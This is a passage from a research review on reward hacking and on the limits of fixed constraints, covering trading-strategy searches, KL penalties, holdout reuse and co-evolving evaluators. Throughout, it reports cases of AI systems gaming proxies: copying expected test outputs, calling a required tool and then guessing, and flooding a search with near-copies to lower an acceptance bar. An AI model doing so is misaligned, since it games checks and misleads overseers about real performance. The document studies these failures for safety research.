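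The evidence that these controls matter more than the choice of model is weaker. Three leading models made about equally good decisions when the researchers replayed 416 recorded situations. But when the models had to choose a trade in the same situation several times, one changed its choice in 35% of cases and two others in roughly 90% to 95%. Model choice is hard to assess from the live data, because 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July used the same model. The slider results may also partly reflect the users, since cautious people probably choose lower settings and write more cautious instructions. Barton and colleagues did not test agents that could move their own sliders.

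### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of fixing the rules, a researcher would have to run the same model on the same data with and without permission to edit the rules, then test both searches on holdout data that neither could access. Without that comparison, the failures Gençay and Zhang report may have occurred because the models found no real edge, in which case they would have failed under any rules.

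Results from other systems with frozen rules vary widely. In *AQuA*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model choose a trading system's settings but did not let it change the data or the evaluator. They report a holdout Sharpe ratio of up to 2.50, and about 2.0 under a stricter procedure that fixed every setting using only earlier data.

Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had less success with Chinese shares in *Quant-Arena*. They let nine models test at most five strategies each per run on data from 2022 and 2023, then scored one final strategy on 2024. Only one of 38 configurations beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points, though the benchmark did not include trading costs. Testing and revising a strategy, rather than writing it in one attempt, raised the average score by 10.4 points on the research years but only 5.7 on 2024. Part of the gain from feedback was therefore limited to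 the research years, even though the models had loosened no rules.

These systems used different markets, models and data, so comparing them cannot reveal what the frozen rules contributed.

### An acceptance bar that the search can move

A follow-up by Gençay (2026), *Can a search hold its own bar?*, comes closer to the missing comparison. The model still cannot edit the rules, but its trials determine how strict one of them is. After each trial, the system recalculates the deflated test's bar, √V × E_N, from the N trials so far and accepts only strategies that exceed it.

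A new trial raises E_N, but if its score is average, it also lowers V, the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios. Gençay shows that the second effect is larger after the first few trials. An average trial lowers √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N) and raises E_N by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).

For example, suppose 30 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bar is then about 1.04. If the search adds 30 strategies that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the bar to about 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9, which failed before, would now pass, although nobody has edited the formula.

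Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-copies with average scores into 12 recorded searches. The bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for V reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the bar only to rise prevented it. A script added the copies, so the test shows the loophole exists but not that a model would use it. When GPT-4.1 could see the bar, 69% of its trials were near-copies, versus 65% when it could not. With three runs in each group, that difference is too small to show the model was exploiting the bar.

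The system reported finding nothing it could certify in 36 of 37 full searches with an acceptance bar. It reported a strategy in all 16 searches without a bar, where it had no rule for rejecting its best one. The holdout confidence interval included zero in all 53 searches. The bar therefore changed what the system reported but had no clear effect on the quality of the strategies it found. Gençay did not plant a strategy with a real edge, so the experiment does not show how often the bar would reject a good one.

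The follow-up also makes the verdict on the original 102-trial search less certain. Many trials in the new searches were so similar that 100 amounted to six to eight independent ones. Correcting for this overlap would lower the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. If the same correction applied to the original search, the best strategy's deflated score would rise from 0.86 to between about 0.93 and 0.97, so it might have passed the 0.95 test before failing on the holdout. Gençay still uses the full count during the search, because a bar based on the number of independent trials would fall even faster when the model submitted near-copies.

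## What fixed constraints cannot do

Fixing a constraint stops an optimiser from loosening it, but the search can still end in a degenerate solution. The optimiser may satisfy the constraint without serving its purpose, or the constraint may limit the wrong quantity. A fixed test also becomes less reliable as a search reuses it, and fixing a limit that the designer set wrongly preserves the mistake.

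### Satisfying a rule without serving its purpose

A constraint is a measurable stand-in for something the designer wants, so it is a proxy too. The trading firm requires at least 120 trades because it wants enough evidence to tell skill from luck. Suppose a strategy makes only ten. The program can bring the backtest's count to 120 without changing the limit or the way trades are counted, by splitting each trade into twelve smaller orders a minute apart. The orders in each group gain and lose together, so the firm still has only about ten independent results.

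*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* collects similar cases from AI training. Agents that must use a search tool may call it and then guess the answer. Agents that must write code to pass a set of tests may copy the expected outputs into the program. Some models that must draw a box around an object in a picture draw it around the whole picture, which can count as a hit although the model has located nothing. The survey attributes these cases to compression, meaning that a simple check gives the same score to many different behaviours, some of which are much easier to produce than the one the designer intended.

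Designers can respond by adding constraints. The survey describes a system that penalises the size of the box, and the trading firm could require 120 trades on separate days. A constraint can help even if it doesn't capture everything the designer wants. In the earlier illustration, a cap of 0.5 on position size led to the best possible growth even though the backtest was wrong.

Designers usually add a rule only after someone has noticed an exploit. The survey warns that a fixed collection of known exploits encourages designers to tune their safeguards to those exploits and miss new ones. Zhang's frozen trading rules, for instance, allowed a strategy whose payoff came mostly from the market's drift. A rule can also be too loose to be useful, as when the cap of four violations guaranteed nothing about the cleaning robot's behaviour.

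### Limits on how far a model may drift

Developers who train a language model on a proxy reward usually limit how far it may drift from a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the new model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

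KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model gives more of the answers that the reference model rarely gave. Developers usually subtract λ times this divergence from the reward, which makes it a soft constraint.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time. Training raises this to 10% and scales down all other answers in proportion. The divergence is then

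0.1 ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.14.

A KL limit restricts how much the model changes, but not whether the change is an improvement. The KL divergence can be the same whether the model learns to give an excellent answer or to exploit the scorer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect of optimising language models against a reward model, a network trained to score answers. A separate "gold standard" reward served as the true objective. As the models moved further from their starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues note that the fall was less steep with larger reward models and more training data.

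Gao and colleagues studied methods including best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. They fitted its gold score with the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. A KL limit at or below the peak prevents the decline, but a designer needs some measure of the true objective to find the peak.

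Best-of-n also shows how much exploitation a modest KL limit can allow. Wahi cites a proof that best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and the scorer rates it above everything else. Best-of-16 then returns the exploit 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

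#### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a very tight KL limit can fail if the proxy sometimes gives enormous scores by mistake. Suppose the reference model has a 1/M² probability of producing a worthless answer that scores M points, and its other answers score about zero on average. Training then raises the probability of the worthless answer to 1/√M.

| Score of the worthless answer | New probability | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence |
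|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0027 |

The proxy gain grows while the drift shrinks, so no KL limit above zero keeps the gain small. This happens because the errors are heavy-tailed, so extreme scores become rare only slowly as they get larger. If the probability fell exponentially with the score, raising the score would require much more drift, and a tight limit would keep the gain small.

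Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores under a KL penalty while doing no better on the true objective than the reference model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the theorem shows that a KL penalty can't guarantee safety in general, but it doesn't show that those models fail.

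#### Prompt-edit budgets

Some systems adapt by rewriting their instructions instead of retraining the model. A designer might limit how many words each edit may change, but Wahi points out that this doesn't limit how much the system's behaviour changes. One new line can change a system's answers completely, while a long addition may have little effect. An edit that gives the system access to a file containing the answers could be short enough to stay within the limit.

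A KL limit restricts behaviour directly but leaves the reviewer with a large set of model weights that are hard to interpret. A reviewer can read a prompt edit, compare it with the old version and undo it. In one incident that Wahi reports, incorrect labels led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A word limit might well have allowed that deletion, but a person reading the edit could have caught it. Wahi's comparison is a theoretical framework with published examples, and he ran no new experiments on language models.

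### Planning for the worst plausible objective

A designer can choose a drift limit more carefully by starting from an assumption about the proxy's errors. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on the earlier definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy and the true reward correlate under a reference policy. They assume that the true reward could be any function that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions.

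Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let D be its chi-squared divergence from the reference, a measure of drift that compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. Liu and colleagues prove that

improvement in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the average proxy reward to 1. If D is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If D is 5, the bound falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the true reward could fall despite the same proxy gain.

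Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that penalises drift but relies on a single proxy. Across five environments, their method gave better worst-case rewards. It also gave higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

The guarantee requires a value for r, and it covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy already does. If the trading firm's reference policy never borrows, the true reward for borrowing could be arbitrarily low without contradicting the assumed correlation. The firm would have to rule out borrowing or find other evidence about it.

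### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derive their early-stopping rule from a geometric picture. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in these coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces.

An optimiser first moves in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

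Let θ be the largest angle that the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward, and φ the angle between the optimiser's current path and the proxy. The angle between the path and the true reward could then be as large as φ + θ. If this is more than 90°, going further could reduce the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop when

φ > 90° − θ.

With θ at 30°, the optimiser stops once its path has turned more than 60° away from the proxy's direction. At that angle, the proxy is still rising at half its original rate per unit of distance, so stopping there means giving up proxy gains that look worthwhile.

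The rule guarantees that the true reward will not fall, but it stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. In the experiments, stopping this early lost a sizeable share of the reward.

If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails, and the optimiser may do as much damage as it would without the rule. Setting θ larger than necessary keeps the rule safe but makes it stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. The rule is also harder to apply to large systems, because it depends on how often a policy takes each action in each state, and estimates of this can be noisy and require a lot of resources.

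### Tests that wear out

A holdout gives a fair estimate of performance only if the candidates do not depend on it. A search that repeatedly receives pass-or-fail results from the holdout breaks this condition, even if it never receives a score.

Suppose the trading firm holds back 100 days of prices and tells the program only whether a list of predictions got the market's direction right on more than half of them. The program submits random lists of ups and downs. By luck, a typical list is right on about 46 or 54 of the days. The program keeps each accepted list and reverses each rejected one, so its lists are typically right on about 54 days each. It then takes a majority vote among the lists for each day. With 101 lists, the vote is right on about 79 of the 100 days. On any other 100 days, it would be right about half the time.

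Few firms would accept a strategy that is just a list of dates, and each verdict would usually reveal less in a search over more realistic strategies. But every verdict depends on those particular 100 days, and the search can use what it reveals to choose later candidates.

#### Accounting for the leak

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, an acceptance rule for agents that reuse a benchmark. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of candidates tested, but assume that nobody used the test data to choose them. REUSE returns only its decisions and accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current candidates.

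If each round has K candidates, and the rule has accepted p changes in the t − 1 earlier rounds, the number of possible sequences is

C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had an acceptance. In round ten, with eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 sequences. REUSE divides its overall error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise. With an overall allowance of 5%, a candidate in the first round gets about 0.16%, while one in this tenth round gets about two in a billion.

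If the test data are a fair sample and the search receives only the accept-or-reject decisions, there is at least a 95% probability that all accepted changes are real improvements. This guarantee makes the test less sensitive over successive rounds. Suppose the benchmark has 2,000 tasks and the two versions differ on 10% of them. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect then rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 4.5 in the tenth, by Sun and colleagues' formula.

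The researchers tried the method on a program that classifies types of forest. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and they ran each acceptance rule 30 times at each of two test sizes. They counted an acceptance as false if the change did not improve the program's performance on 50,000 other examples.

| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 test examples | Final gain (points) | False acceptances, 10,000 test examples | Final gain (points) |
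|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the test | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, building on one of the four best versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Standard correction for the number of tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The false acceptances did little lasting harm, since accepting the largest gain on the test led to almost the same final improvement as REUSE. The reused test overstated that improvement by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 points with 10,000. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge earlier studies in which reused benchmarks often showed less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

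The experiment does not show how much hiding the scores helped. The standard correction also had no false acceptances, even though the search could see its scores. REUSE also screened candidates on separate development data first. In ten additional runs with 2,000 examples, it used the protected test only about four times per run. A version that used the test in every round made no false acceptances but accepted only one change per run on average with the smaller test.

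A designer can therefore keep the protected test reliable for longer by screening candidates elsewhere and using the test only on the few that look promising. Fresh data also help, but the trading firm gets new prices only one trading day at a time and may need years of them to identify a modest edge.

### Limits that need revising

A designer who sets a limit before the search may not know enough to set it well, as with the overcautious cap of 0.1 in the earlier illustration. A test can also become inaccurate when people act on its results. For example, a trading strategy that works with small orders may fail with large ones, because large orders move the price. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated games in *When Better Gets Worse*. At each of 90 decision points, a fixed test scored several proposed updates to an agent. The researchers then measured how each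 update performed once the agent's surroundings had responded to it. At 51 of these points, none of the test's top choices was among the best updates after deployment.

In one poker game, some updates that the test had rated as improvements made the agent worse once its opponents responded. The share was 2.5% after one step of response and 51.7% after eight. The agent had not written or altered the test, and it did not need to exploit a flaw in it.

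Wang and colleagues suggest using a limited number of realistic tests on cases where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. The benefit was small in another poker game and uncertain in a set of multi-agent games.

#### The case for evaluators that change

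Training can also lead an agent to behave in ways its evaluator was not built to judge. Some researchers therefore update the evaluator along with the agent, an approach they call co-evolution. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that searches for better agents and evaluators at the same time. Its name refers to the hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

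With co-evolution, a panel of reviewers accepted 40.5% of the system's papers, up from 21.8%. The system also trained a new reviewer on AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and the new reviewer was equally strict with human and machine writing. The panel's approval is also a proxy, so the higher acceptance rate alone does not establish that the papers were better science.

*EvoRS* (2026) gives more direct evidence on reward hacking. In writing tasks, hacking became more common during training with both a static reward system and a baseline that updated its scoring rubrics. Hacking stayed less common under EvoRS, which revises the reward system in response to the model's latest behaviour, and fell further after a revision. The component that made the revisions had no access to the categories the researchers used to count hacking, so it could not tune the rewards to their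 audit.

On a role-play benchmark, the model scored 64.5 before training. It scored 62.0 after training with RaR, a method that grades answers against written rubrics, and 66.4 after training with EvoRS. The scores were similar with a second reward model, at 62.8 for RaR and 65.7 for EvoRS.

The data used to update an evaluator also matter. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that training an evaluator on the current model's answers produced larger gains than continuing to train it on answers from an earlier version. Continued training on the old answers could make the evaluator worse.

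#### Who should make the revision

An evaluator and an agent that learn only from each other may settle on shortcuts that satisfy both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a system in which the model's own rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that such systems still need human preference data.

Some designs restrict when an evaluator may change. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one design that updates its reward model only when several critics agree, and another that updates a critic only if acting on its advice improves the agent. Requiring agreement reduces the effect of one critic's mistakes, but not of mistakes that all the critics share. Requiring improvement helps only if the measure of improvement is sound.

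A stronger safeguard is to give the revision to someone who does not gain from a higher score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine partly does this by scoring new evaluators against held-out correct answers, so an evaluator cannot win just by giving the agents high scores. In the trading firm, risk managers whose pay does not depend on trading profits could revise the borrowing cap, using evidence that the program did not select.

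This arrangement removes the incentive to loosen the limit for a better score, but the managers may still be slow or mistaken. Held-out data becomes less reliable if they consult it repeatedly, so they need new evidence from time to time.

### Unchanging, hidden and outside write access

People who call a test or limit "fixed" may mean that it does not change during the search, that the optimiser cannot see it, or that the optimiser cannot edit it. These properties can occur separately. A published borrowing cap may be unchanging and impossible for the program to edit, but it isn't hidden. The program can neither see nor edit a secret holdout that the firm replaces every quarter, but the holdout changes. In Gençay's follow-up study, the model could not edit the acceptance bar, yet the model's trials moved it.

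The evidence for using tests that agents cannot edit comes mainly from Guo and colleagues' external audit of Atari agents, which usually helped even when the agents could see its scores. Their comparison of the hidden audit with the agents' own tests is less clear, because the two tests differed both in who wrote them and in whether the agents could see them.

The most direct evidence for hiding an audit's scores is that most of those agents did worse once they could see them. The 100-day example illustrates how verdicts can leak information from a hidden test. The REUSE experiment combined hidden scores with a stricter rule and separate screening, so it does not isolate the effect of hiding the scores.

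The results from EvoRS and DynamicRubric favour revising an evaluator as the agent changes, but they do not support letting the agent make the revisions. The frozen trading systems combined all three properties, so we cannot tell from their results which one mattered.

KL limits fail for a different reason. If the proxy has heavy-tailed errors, a KL limit can fail even when it is fixed, hidden and impossible for the optimiser to edit, because it does not restrict the quantity that matters.
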